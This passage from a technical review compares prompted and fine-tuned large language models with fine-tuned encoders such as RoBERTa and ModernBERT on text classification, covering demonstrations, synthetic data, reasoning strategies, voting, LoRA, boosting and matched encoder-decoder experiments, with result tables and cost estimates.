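LLMs seem to benefit from more demonstrations when a task has more classes. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of illegal advertising detection, most LLMs gained little beyond 16 to 32 demonstrations on two-class tasks but were still improving at 128 on multiclass tasks. Covering more classes also takes up more of the prompt. *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a standard way to build such prompts, which adds one random example per class in turn until the prompt reaches the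 token limit. With this method, covering each class in CLINC150 once takes 150 demonstrations.

When more demonstrations raise a model's score, the model may be learning the task from them or only using them to recognise a task it can already do. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) separates the two by replacing the label names with numbers, so that the model can learn what a label means only from the demonstrations.

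Results on tables of data suggest that learning from the prompt alone can be weak. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) gives a prompted Qwen model and a random forest, a conventional classifier built from decision trees, the same 8 to 512 labelled rows. As the number of rows increased, the random forest's score on one dataset rose from 59.9 to 90.7, while Qwen's went from 60.7 to 59.9. On another, the random forest rose from 46.1 to 90.6 and Qwen from 41.1 to 48.7. The gap should be smaller on text, because Qwen's knowledge of language is little help with columns of numbers. Further training on many such tables raised Qwen's score with 512 rows to 84.0 on the first dataset, but helped much less on the second.

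The cost of long prompts is easier to estimate. In the Valdes Gonzalez study, adding four examples to GPT-4o's prompt for AG News raised the cost of classifying a million stories from $276 to $904, or about 63 tokens per example. A prompt with 1,000 such examples would cost about 16 cents per story, or $157,000 per million, because the model would process the examples again for each story. BERT, which uses the labelled examples only during fine-tuning, cost $10 per million. Storing the processed examples and reusing them for every story would make the long prompt cheaper, though probably not by enough to get near BERT's price.

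There is little direct evidence on whether current LLMs given thousands of demonstrations match fine-tuned encoders on text classification. The break-even points from Pecher and colleagues are among the best available, but the models they tested could fit far fewer examples in a prompt than current ones can.

### Training data written by language models

The tests described so far were mostly in English. Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, used 32 datasets, covering four tasks in eight languages, and also tested classifiers trained on texts that LLMs wrote. The tasks were to classify tweets by sentiment (three labels), Bible verses (six labels), and commands to a voice assistant, first by domain (18 labels) and then by intent (60 labels). Four LLMs classified the texts without examples, and the strongest was a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

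On sentiment, GPT-4 and Aya-Expanse, an open model with 8 billion parameters, beat a logistic regression trained on vectors from a multilingual encoder for all 1,839 labelled tweets. On the other three tasks, classifiers trained on the full data did better than any zero-shot model, and the gap grew with the number of labels.

Vajjala and Shimangaud also fine-tuned a small model on only ten examples per label. It beat GPT-4 by more than five points with 60 examples on the Bible verses and with 180 on the 18 domains. On the 60 intents, it was about as accurate as GPT-4 with 600 examples. On sentiment, 30 examples weren't enough to match GPT-4. On three of the four tasks, then, 600 examples or fewer were enough to match a zero-shot prompt, which fits most of the estimates from Pecher and colleagues.

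With real training data, the accuracy gap between the best and worst language averaged 29 points for the logistic regression and 13 points for GPT-4. On the 18 domains, the logistic regression reached 90% in English and 58% in Arabic, although both languages had about 12,000 training texts. A break-even point measured in English may therefore be far too low for a language that the small model represents badly.

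To replace human labels, Vajjala and Shimangaud had GPT-4, Qwen2.5 and Aya-Expanse write the same number of example texts for each label. A developer pays for these texts once and can then run a cheap classifier. In their multilingual tests, a logistic regression trained only on synthetic texts matched or beat the open LLMs used as zero-shot classifiers on every task except sentiment. An earlier study, *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023), compared real and synthetic training data on ten datasets to find out how much the subjectivity of the task matters.

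The classifier trained on synthetic texts even beat GPT-4 on the 18 domains, which is surprising because GPT-4 had written a third of those texts. This is probably because Vajjala and Shimangaud took the texts from the set they had generated for the 60 intents. Grouping the intents into domains would have given the classifier part of the annotators' labelling convention, which GPT-4 lacked when it was given only the 18 domain names. Synthetic texts can't supply a convention that the prompt leaves out, since the LLM writes them based on its own interpretation of each label.

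Training on texts from all three LLMs gave better results than training on texts from any one of them. Vajjala and Shimangaud credit the variety of the texts, but the combined set was also three times as large, and they didn't test a set of that size from a single model. The texts cost more to produce in Arabic and Hindi, where the same amount of writing sometimes took three times as many tokens.

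## Experiments on prompts, examples, reasoning and voting

The experiments with growing training sets gave the encoder more data and mostly kept the LLM's prompt the same. Other researchers instead keep the same LLM and add definitions or better examples to its prompt, ask it to reason before answering, or collect several answers and take a vote. A developer could do without a training set if these changes made a prompted LLM score as high as a fine-tuned encoder, but the changes that help most with topic labels usually use a training set too.

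### How CARP works

Sun and colleagues designed CARP, short for clue and reasoning prompting, for GPT-3.5 in 2023. They thought that prompted LLMs lagged behind fine-tuned models for two reasons. LLMs reasoned poorly about things like irony and negation, and a prompt, which could then hold at most 4,096 tokens, had room for only a few labelled examples. CARP has five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 lists clues in the text, such as keywords, tone and references.
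2. It reasons from those clues, taking negation and irony into account.
3. It chooses a label.
4. To supply examples for the prompt, an encoder turns every training text into a vector, and the software picks the 16 texts whose vectors are closest to that of the text to be classified.
5. GPT-3.5 answers several times, and the software adds up the probabilities it gave each label and takes the label with the highest total.

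Given the phrase "press the delete key" from a film review, GPT-3.5 listed "delete key" as a clue, wrote that deleting means removing something, and answered "negative". The answer fits, but the reasoning doesn't account for the reviewer's joke.

Each example in the prompt also needs clues and reasoning, which would take too long to write by hand for thousands of training texts. Sun and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write them in advance from each training text and its correct label. If the shop had filed a message under refund, GPT-3.5 would explain why refund was right, so the examples can convey some of the annotators' labelling convention.

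These are the accuracies as the steps accumulate:

| Prompt for GPT-3.5 | R8 | R52 | Movie Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 90.19 | 89.06 | 88.69 |
| With 16 random examples | 91.58 | 91.56 | 89.15 |
| With clues and reasoning as well | 97.60 | 96.19 | 90.03 |
| With the 16 examples retrieved by a fine-tuned RoBERTa | 98.29 | 96.82 | 91.90 |
| With a vote over several runs | 98.78 | 96.95 | 92.39 |
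| *RoBERTa-large alone* | 97.76 | 96.42 | 91.16 |

All the steps together raised accuracy by 8.6 points on R8, 7.9 on R52 and 3.7 on Movie Reviews. Whether clues and reasoning contribute most on the two news datasets depends on the order in which the steps are added. On R8 they added 6.0 points with random examples but only 2.7 with retrieved ones, and on R52 they added 4.6 and 1.0 points respectively. The steps overlap, probably because retrieved examples and worked explanations both show how the annotators used the topics. Asking for clues without giving any examples added only 1.3 to 2.7 points.

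Sun and colleagues also tested which parts of the examples mattered by removing them. On R8, accuracy fell from 98.29 to 95.29 without the clues and to 97.82 without the reasoning. Removing the labels hardly changed it (98.18), since the label can already be inferred from the clues and reasoning.

### Whether the trained encoder could do the job alone

Sun and colleagues picked CARP's examples with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the task's own labels. (Scherp and colleagues write in one passage of their review that it was fine-tuned on a general language-inference task instead.) Picking examples with SimCSE, a general-purpose sentence encoder, gave lower scores.

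The fine-tuned RoBERTa that retrieves the examples is already a classifier, so a developer could use it without GPT-3.5. The full pipeline correctly classified 44 more sentences than RoBERTa-large on Movie Reviews, but only about 22 more articles on R8 and 14 more on R52. With retrieved examples but no clues, reasoning or voting, GPT-3.5 scored 0.3 to 2.2 points lower than RoBERTa-large on all three datasets. It did worse even though its prompt came close to containing RoBERTa's answer, since the nearest texts in a fine-tuned classifier's vector space mostly have the label that the classifier would choose.

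The objection is weaker against the version that uses SimCSE, because that version needs labelled texts but no trained classifier. Without voting, it scored 97.83 on R8, 96.27 on R52 and 90.74 on Movie Reviews, each within half a point of RoBERTa-large, though it costs much more per text.

CARP's score also fell less than RoBERTa's when the labelled texts came from a different source. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on Yelp reviews and tested it on SST-2's film reviews, where it scored 88.78, compared with 95.99 after training on SST-2. CARP scored 96.29 with Yelp examples, half a point less than with SST-2 examples. This is a good reason to prefer CARP when the labelled texts differ from the ones to be classified.

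The evidence also doesn't support their claim that CARP with 16 labelled examples per class does about as well as a supervised model with 1,024 per class. Their RoBERTa barely learned anything from small samples. With 16 examples for each of AG News's four topics it scored 21.87%, worse than guessing, and with 128 it reached only 38.19%. In Pecher and colleagues' tests, an encoder needed only about 40 labelled texts in total to match the best zero-shot prompt on that dataset. On all five datasets, CARP also scored between one and three and a half points lower with 16 examples per class to choose from than with no examples, so its strong results with few labels came from GPT-3.5's earlier training.

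### Longer reasoning

CARP was an early case of asking an LLM to reason before it classifies. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, tested how much such reasoning helps newer models. They used five datasets: AG News, TREC's question types, SST-2, and two collections of tweets, one for detecting irony and one for sarcasm. The prompts contained no labelled examples. They compared a direct answer with six strategies:

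- chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step
- self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several chains of thought
- tree of thought, in which the model explores several branches at each step and continues the most promising
- graph of thought, which can also merge and revisit branches
- bagging of cues, in which the model writes several separate sets of cues, draws a tentative label from each and combines them
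- long chain of thought, with up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512

Guo and colleagues mention ten LLMs in their abstract, but their results cover nine, four small and five large. They ran every combination five times. The table averages macro-F1 over the five large models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max. The last column gives the tokens used on AG News as a multiple of those used for a direct answer, first for GPT-5.2 and then for DeepSeek-V3.2. These multiples are calculated from the efficiency scores in the paper.

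| Strategy | AG News | TREC | SST-2 | Irony | Sarcasm | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 85.5 | 87.7 | 94.6 | 77.5 | 62.8 | 1, 1 |
| Chain of thought | 86.3 | 88.7 | 94.4 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 3, 5 |
| Self-consistency | 86.6 | 88.8 | 94.9 | 77.7 | 65.2 | 13, 25 |
| Tree of thought | 78.9 | 77.9 | 90.2 | 76.9 | 65.4 | 20, 79 |
| Graph of thought | 83.8 | 87.1 | 93.8 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 22, 51 |
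| Bagging of cues | 86.1 | 89.5 | 94.8 | 76.9 | 63.8 | 5, 12 |
| Long chain of thought | 86.8 | 87.8 | 94.9 | 79.8 | 67.9 | 3, 12 |

Guo and colleagues report that chain of thought and self-consistency typically improve large models' scores by 1% to 3%. Averaged over all five datasets, the gain is half a point for chain of thought and one point for self-consistency. Many strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer. Tree of thought was among those that used the most tokens, and it lowered scores on four of the five datasets. On AG News, it lowered DeepSeek's score from 81.5 to 65.4.

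Reasoning helped more with irony and sarcasm, where the literal meaning misleads. With a long chain of thought, Kimi's score on sarcasm rose from 56.4 to 68.9 and GPT-5.2's from 75.0 to 79.4, but Gemini and Qwen3-Max scored slightly lower than with a direct answer. Gemini's direct answers used about five times as many tokens on AG News as GPT-5.2's, so Gemini was probably reasoning even when prompted for a direct answer.

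Some of the largest gains came from small models that started with very low scores. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters classified only 32% of the sarcasm tweets correctly when it answered directly, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, and 80% with tree of thought. It had probably labeled most tweets as sarcastic when answering directly, and longer reasoning may mainly have corrected that bias.

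Reasoning did not close the gap on AG News. The best combination of model and strategy reached 88.6, about six points below the fine-tuned encoders in the Valdes Gonzalez study, which used a different part of the test data. A lack of capability doesn't seem to explain the gap, since GPT-3.5 had scored 90.72% on AG News with a direct answer in the CARP experiments, and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 87.8% here. A model can't work out by reasoning for longer whether the annotators put a story about a new Apple shop under business or technology.

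### Definitions, label names and examples

A prompt can state the annotators' rules directly. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) tested this in *Navigating the Prompt Space* with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on two tasks from political science. The models sorted the titles of US congressional bills into 21 policy topics, and judged whether survey answers about the country's most important problem expressed any emotion. The researchers tried all eight combinations of three additions to the prompt: descriptions of the labels, short notes on tricky points, and a few examples of each label.

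The notes show how a prompt can supply a labelling convention. The official scheme for classifying bills puts abortion under civil rights, but the models kept labelling it as health, so Gunes and colleagues added a note about this. For the survey answers, the note gave the rough frequency expected for each label, which an encoder can learn from its training set.

Any one of the three additions brought most of the improvement, and adding a second or third helped little or sometimes lowered the score. For the survey answers, GPT-4o's F1 ranged from about 75 to 90 depending only on the prompt and how many answers it contained. That range is wider than many of the gaps between encoders and LLMs in the direct comparisons, so an LLM shouldn't be judged on a single prompt.

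They also varied the number of texts per prompt, from 1 to 1,000 bill titles. In more than half of the configurations, a larger batch was more accurate than classifying one title at a time, although scores fell noticeably at 1,000, especially for GPT-4o. Larger batches are also cheaper, because the developer pays for the instructions once per batch. When each title is sent separately, the long descriptions of 21 topics cost far more than the title itself.

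A higher score doesn't prove that a model applies the definitions in its prompt. It may rely on the ordinary meaning of the label names, or copy the labels of similar examples. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, separated these influences using sentences from party manifestos, news reports of protests in the US and reports of political violence in Pakistan. They retrieved examples with a general sentence encoder that they had not trained on the task. The table gives the scores of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, in F1 weighted by how common each label is:

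| Prompt contains | Manifestos (49 labels) | Protests (5 labels) | Violence (12 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label names | 44.3 | 66.4 | 59.1 |
| Label names and definitions | 48.5 | 65.2 | 70.4 |
| Retrieved examples | 61.0 | 68.5 | 80.5 |
| Definitions and retrieved examples | 57.0 | 63.9 | 80.6 |

Examples similar to the text being classified helped much more than definitions on the manifestos and the violence reports. Adding the definitions to these examples made no difference on the violence reports and lowered the score by four points or more on the other two tasks. Random examples always lowered the score. Taking the nearest examples overall worked better than taking the nearest few from every label, even though it gave the model fewer examples.

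Mishra and colleagues then removed the LLM and gave each text the most common label among its retrieved examples. For Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, this vote recovered 74% to 93% of the gain from retrieval on the manifestos and the violence reports. The complete prompt still beat the vote in five of six comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.6 points, and its lead was largest where the retrieved examples' labels were evenly divided. Much of the gain from CARP's retrieval step may likewise come from the labels of its retrieved examples, which a few lines of code could count without GPT-3.5.

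Mishra and colleagues tested whether models follow written definitions by shuffling the definitions so that each appeared under the wrong label name. On the protest reports, Mistral chose the annotators' original label 56% of the time and the label that now matched the definition 11% of the time. Llama with 70 billion parameters did better in a smaller test, but it still chose the original label 57% of the time and the matching one 24.5%. Sun and colleagues had found something similar with GPT-3.5. CARP's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 96.86 to 64.63 when "positive" meant unfavourable reviews and "negative" favourable ones, but it was 95.06 when the label names were meaningless codes.

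Examples can override the usual meaning of a label name. When every definition had a new label name but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral's F1 under the new scheme was about 2. Relabelling the examples to match raised it to between 49 and 70. If the shop decided to treat empty boxes as refunds and changed only the definition in its prompt, old examples marked "delivery" could lead the model to keep applying the old rule.

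The test probably exaggerates how often models would ignore a revised definition because, unlike most real rule changes, a shuffled definition contradicts plain English. Neither model is recent, and newer ones may follow instructions more closely.

### Why voting adds less than the arithmetic promises

If five people each answer a question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right more often than any one of them. The majority is correct when three, four or five of them are, and the chances of these outcomes add up as follows, with *p* as the accuracy of one voter:

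10·p³(1 − p)² + 5·p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 20.48% + 40.96% + 32.77% = 94.21%

By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy on a two-way choice when each voter is right less than half the time. If five independent voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

Answers from LLMs are not independent, because a text that misleads one run will often mislead the next. Suppose that each voter is still right 80% of the time but that all five fail on the same hard texts, and make independent mistakes on the rest:

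| Texts that all five voters get wrong | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 94.2% |
| 10% | 80% | 89.0% |
| 15% | 80% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 80% | 80.0% |

When voters share three-quarters of their mistakes, as in the third row, about two-thirds of the gain from voting disappears. Tasks that depend on a labelling convention should produce many shared mistakes, since every run lacks the same rule.

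Niimi (2025), in *A Simple Ensemble Strategy for LLM Inference*, ran Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters five times on 1,000 Yelp restaurant reviews, asking for a rating from one to five stars, and took the median. Accuracy rose from 74.9% for a single run to 77.8%. Five runs with independent errors would have reached about 90%, so the median achieved roughly a fifth of the possible gain. It still nearly matched a single run of the version with 70 billion parameters, which scored 77.9% and took more than twice as long as the five runs of the small one. The median also made large errors rarer, which accuracy doesn't measure.

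Other measured gains are even smaller. CARP's vote added 0.5 points on R8 and Movie Reviews and 0.1 on R52. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, voting over several chains of thought scored about half a point higher than a single chain but used about five times as many tokens. They set the models to answer with a good deal of randomness, which tends to favour voting over a single run. Bagging of cues, which varies the evidence behind each vote, scored half a point below voting over full chains but used less than half as many tokens.

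Voters that differ more should share fewer mistakes. Ensembles of fine-tuned LLMs offer some support for this. In *Nürnberg NLP at PsyDefDetect*, Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) gained nothing by adding voters trained in the same way, but did gain by mixing training methods and base models. Disagreement can also flag labels that may be wrong. Gunes and colleagues describe an earlier study by two of them, in which the best results came from accepting a label only when several LLMs agreed and sending the rest to people. The shop could sort its mail this way and have staff read only the messages on which the models disagree.

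### An encoder's prediction as a hint

A fine-tuned encoder and a prompted LLM differ in their training and in what they know about the task, so their mistakes should overlap less than those of two runs of one model. Beno (2025), in *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, combined the two by adding the encoder's predicted label to the LLM's prompt. The LLM could accept it or choose another. The encoder was ELECTRA, a relative of BERT that learns in pretraining to detect which words in a text have been replaced. Beno fine-tuned it on 102,097 reviews, each negative, neutral or positive. Some were film reviews from SST and the rest were business reviews from the two rounds of a dataset called DynaSent. These are the macro-F1 scores, averaged over two runs:

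| Model | All reviews | DynaSent, round 1 | DynaSent, round 2 | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 79.4 | 81.2 | 77.0 | 70.0 |
| ELECTRA-base alone | 79.1 | 82.1 | 70.7 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o mini with ELECTRA-base's label | 82.5 | 86.4 | 75.3 | 70.9 |
| ELECTRA-large alone | 82.8 | 86.2 | 77.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o mini with ELECTRA-large's label | 83.8 | 87.7 | 78.7 | 71.8 |

GPT-4o mini and the smaller ELECTRA model, ELECTRA-base, scored about the same on their own, and combining them through the hint scored about three points higher than either. The gain came mainly from DynaSent's first round, which supplied 79% of the training reviews. On the second round, where ELECTRA-base was six points weaker than GPT-4o mini, the hint lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 77.0 to 75.3, evidently because it sometimes followed wrong hints.

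Beno also tried giving the LLM the encoder's probabilities, similar labelled reviews, or both. None of these beat giving it the label alone. GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on the same reviews scored 86.7 without a hint and 81.1 with ELECTRA-base's label, so a hint can lower the score of a model that already outperforms the encoder.

The objection to CARP applies here too. ELECTRA-large alone scored 82.8, slightly more than GPT-4o mini with help from the smaller encoder. Training ELECTRA-large cost $53, compared with $10 for the smaller encoder, but classifying each review then requires no paid LLM call. Adding GPT-4o mini to ELECTRA-large raised the score by one point, not much more than the variation between runs.

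Calling the LLM less often would reduce the cost. Beno describes a system by Andrade and colleagues in which a RoBERTa model classifies every text and passes on to Llama 2 only those it classifies with low confidence. How well this works depends on the encoder's calibration, because texts it misclassifies with high confidence never reach Llama 2.

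## Experiments that train the large model too

In most of these comparisons, the encoders had two advantages over the prompted LLMs, because they had trained on the task's labelled examples and could process text in both directions. Fine-tuning the LLM on the same examples separates the two. If the encoder's lead comes from training, a fine-tuned LLM should catch up, but if it comes from architecture, an encoder should still beat a decoder of the same size with the same training.

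Cunha and colleagues found that a fine-tuned LLM scored highest on 21 of 22 datasets, which suggests that training matters. But their LLMs were about 60 times as large as BERT, so their benchmark can't isolate the effect of architecture.

### How an LLM learns to classify

A developer can treat the LLM like BERT and attach an output layer that scores each label. In a decoder, only the last token's vector can contain information from the whole text, so the output layer usually takes that vector as input.

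The alternative is to train the model to write the label as text. Each training example is a prompt followed by the correct label, and training makes the label's tokens more probable. One model can learn several tasks this way. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Single and Multi-Task Text Classification Through Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 3 to write two labels for each text. The model was about as accurate as two separately trained models.

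A model trained to write labels can also supply probabilities. In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama on payment records written as text and labelled 0 or 1. They applied the softmax only to the model's scores for those two tokens. The developer can then set a threshold on the resulting probability, as with an encoder.

Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. For an input *x*, the layer computes

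h = Wx + (α / r) · BAx

Here *r* is the rank, the number of rows in A and columns in B, and α sets the size of the correction. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, A and B together have 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144 weights, a 64th as many. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, used this rank for Llama 3 and trained 84 million weights, about 1% of the model and fewer than the 125 million they trained in an encoder. They also stored the original weights in four bits each (a variant known as QLoRA), which lets a model of this size train on a single GPU.

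Some researchers also remove the mask, the part of a decoder that stops each token from using later ones. *Label Supervised LLaMA Finetuning* (2023) reports that the mask substantially hurts performance when the task is to label every word. It should matter less when classifying a whole text, because the last token can use everything before it. After removing the mask, the researchers got their best results by taking the largest value in each dimension across all the token vectors, rather than averaging the vectors or using only the last one.

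### Llama 3 against RoBERTa

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, changing all the weights instead of using LoRA. They compared them with RoBERTa on two datasets. One was 20 Newsgroups, with its usual twenty labels and with seven broader ones taken from the first part of each group's name. The other was MASSIVE, a collection of requests to a voice assistant with 60 possible intents, 11,514 training texts and 2,974 test texts. These are the accuracies, with no examples in the LLMs' prompts:

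| Model | 20 newsgroups | 7 broad groups | 60 intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 88.1 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 52.2 | 41.2 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted | 69.5 | 67.0 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 91.5 | 96.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 80.4 | 74.5 | 81.9 |

The best model overall was the 70-billion-parameter version fine-tuned with five examples in its prompt. It scored 91.9, 96.5 and 90.8, which is 3.8, 2.3 and 0.7 points higher than RoBERTa-large. The 0.7-point lead, on intents, amounts to about 21 requests. The model was also tested on marking the words in a request that give details such as a time or a place, where its F1 was 86.0, compared with 85.0 for RoBERTa.

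Fine-tuning made a far bigger difference than size. It raised the smaller Llama by 39 points on the twenty newsgroups, and once both were fine-tuned, the version with almost nine times as many parameters was no better. Results on the seven broad groups show that the models were learning how the dataset names its newsgroups. It has newsgroups about religion under "alt", "soc" and "talk", and a reader can't tell from a post's meaning which of the three it came from. GPT-4 scored lower with seven labels than with twenty. When the prompt asked for both labels at once, its score on the seven rose to 88.5, probably because a newsgroup's full name begins with its broad group.

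RoBERTa's score is close to what other researchers have reported for encoders on 20 Newsgroups, so Zhao and colleagues don't seem to have trained it badly. It may have been at a disadvantage on long posts, though, because it can read only 512 tokens, while the Llama models had room for 16,384. On the short voice requests, where this limit can't matter, the Llama models' lead nearly disappeared.

The prompted scores are less reliable. With five examples in the prompt, every model without fine-tuning, including GPT-4, scored exactly 0% on both newsgroup tasks. A fault in the prompt or the scoring must have caused this, and it may have lowered some of the other prompted scores too.

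### Seven Llama models in sequence

RGPT, the ensemble that scored highest on ohsumed in the pooled review, uses boosting. Boosting trains models one after another and gives more weight to the examples that the previous model got wrong. After each round, RGPT computes the model's error rate ε on the training examples and a coefficient from it, where *c* is the number of classes:

α = log [(1 − ε) / ε] + log (c − 1)

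(This α is unrelated to the one in LoRA.) The weight of each misclassified example is multiplied by exp(α), and the weight of each correct one is divided by it. Suppose the shop trains on 1,000 messages with three labels and the first model gets 200 wrong. Then α = log 4 + log 2 = log 8, so each misclassified message counts eight times as much as before and each correct one counts an eighth as much. If every message started with a weight of 1, the 200 misclassified messages now have a total weight of 1,600 and the 800 correct ones have a total weight of 100, so the next model learns almost entirely from the first one's errors.

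Zhang and colleagues, who built RGPT, applied these weights by adding copies of the misclassified texts, and had ChatGPT write similar ones. Each model's prompt also includes the previous model's answer and error rate. They tested what each part contributes (the scores are accuracies):

| System | SST-2 | AG News | ohsumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RoBERTa | 96.40 | 94.69 | 72.80 |
| One fine-tuned Llama 2 | 89.23 | 90.53 | 67.73 |
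| Boosted RoBERTa models | 97.47 | 95.84 | 74.70 |
| Boosted Llama 2 models, weighted vote | 98.18 | 96.90 | 76.99 |
| RGPT | 98.68 | 97.61 | 77.41 |

A single fine-tuned Llama 2 scored below RoBERTa on all three datasets. Boosting raised Llama's score on ohsumed by almost ten points and RoBERTa's by only two. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that LLMs are the better starting point.

Alternatively, Zhang and colleagues may have trained their single Llama poorly. It scored 90.53 on AG News, while Cunha and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 95.7 from ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.1, a newer model of similar size. Zhang and colleagues' RoBERTa score on ohsumed is also low. Scherp and colleagues got 75.08 from one carefully tuned RoBERTa, which is higher than the score from the boosted set of RoBERTas. RGPT does lead a good encoder on ohsumed by a small margin, but the experiment can't separate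 the LLM's contribution from that of the extra training rounds and the texts written by ChatGPT.

### Where the larger model gained little

Kanatov and colleagues compared fine-tuned LLMs with an encoder on bug reports for Eclipse, a programming tool. The models had to predict whether each report's recorded severity was critical, major, minor or trivial. The training set had 16,000 reports, split equally among the four classes, and every model was tested on the same 2,000 reports. The encoder was CodeBERT, a RoBERTa-sized model for text and program code.

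| Model | Macro-F1 | Share of critical reports found |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 48.9 | – |
| CodeBERT | 51.8 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 30.5 | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 52.6 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 48.5 | 69% |

The 95% confidence interval for Llama's lead over CodeBERT runs from −1.7 to 3.2 points, so the test doesn't show that either is better. Llama took about 27 times as long per report.

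Fewer than four points separate logistic regression from the best LLM, possibly because the labels are inconsistent. The people who filed the reports chose the severity themselves, and an earlier study found that about half of the duplicate reports in Eclipse and two other projects had different severities for the same problem. Labels like these limit how high any model can score.

Llama's training may also have been inefficient, because its loss covered every token of the instructions and the bug report as well as the six or seven tokens of the answer. Most of the training therefore went into predicting the text of bug reports. Kanatov and colleagues trained each model once. They also estimated the scores for the natural mix of severities, in which trivial reports are rare, and Llama led CodeBERT by 5.5 points in that estimate. It assumes that each model would classify reports of each severity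 the same way as in the balanced test.

Rare labels seem to favour the larger model in another test too. *Half a Percent*, a post for a 2026 course at Central European University, compares two models on consumer complaints sorted into 113 categories, 37 of which had fewer than 50 training examples. One was ModernBERT, a recent encoder with 149 million parameters, and the other was a Qwen2.5 model with 494 million, fine-tuned using LoRA and a new output layer. Their accuracies were almost equal, at 56.6% and 57.0%, but ModernBERT's macro-F1 was 20.9 and Qwen's was 24.0. Qwen had also been pretrained on nine times as much text, which probably helped most with the categories that had few examples.

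The fine-tuned LLM that lost most clearly to encoders was the unmasked Llama in the review by Scherp and colleagues. It scored below them on all three datasets with label hierarchies, with the largest gap on macro-F1. On one of the three, Web of Science, a different way of training gave the opposite result. *Retrieval-style In-Context Learning for Few-shot Hierarchical Text Classification* (2024) reports that a Llama of the same size, trained on a few examples to write out the labels, beat an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. With 16 examples, Llama's F1 was 70.1 and BERT's was 65.9. But a more elaborate system built on BERT, which looked up similar labelled texts, scored 73.7. The way a model is used can apparently matter more than the choice of model.

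### Matched encoders and decoders

All these experiments compare models that differ in size, pretraining text and age as well as in architecture. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed those differences by training their own models, called Ettin, with an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same layers, data order and training schedule, and differ only in the direction of attention and the pretraining task. Most of the models trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and the largest pair on a third of that.

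Both kinds were strong for their size, so the recipe doesn't seem to favour either. Weller and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

They also tested whether a model can switch sides. They took each finished decoder and trained it to fill in blanks for another 50 billion tokens, and took each finished encoder and trained it to predict the next token for as long. These are the MNLI accuracies:

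| Parameters | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder retrained as encoder | Encoder retrained as decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 |

The encoder scored higher than the decoder at every size, by 1.9 to 3.6 points. The 400-million-parameter encoder made about a quarter fewer mistakes than the decoder of the same size, and it also beat the 1-billion-parameter decoder. This is the best evidence that architecture matters for classification when everything else is equal.

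Retraining a decoder as an encoder hardly helped, and at the two largest sizes it lowered the score. This fits the poor result of removing the mask from the Llama model, which had also been pretrained entirely left to right. *Causal2Vec* (2025) reports a similar pattern in searching and comparing texts, where removing the mask doesn't help many LLMs.

The more surprising result is in the last column, where encoders retrained to predict the next token beat the original decoders at all six sizes. Their earlier training to fill in blanks apparently still helped, so the encoder's advantage may depend as much on what it learned in pretraining as on reading in both directions when it classifies.

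Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got a different result at about the same time. In their experiments, models that began with next-token prediction and then learned to fill in blanks did better in nearly all cases than models that only filled in blanks. Weller and colleagues think the results differ because these experiments used only 100 billion tokens. A model that fills in blanks needs more text to catch up because it learns only from the hidden tokens, while a model that predicts the next token learns from every one.

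Weller and colleagues compared encoders with decoders on only one classification task, MNLI. It requires comparing two sentences closely, so attention in both directions may help more there than it would in sorting news by topic. They also chose the best of many training settings for each model, which can make all the scores slightly too high.

Without fine-tuning, the largest decoder averaged 59.0 on ten tasks, including multiple-choice questions and general knowledge, while the largest encoder averaged 50.7. A company that wants one model for many jobs therefore has good reason to build a decoder, even if an encoder would classify better after fine-tuning.

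### Newer encoders

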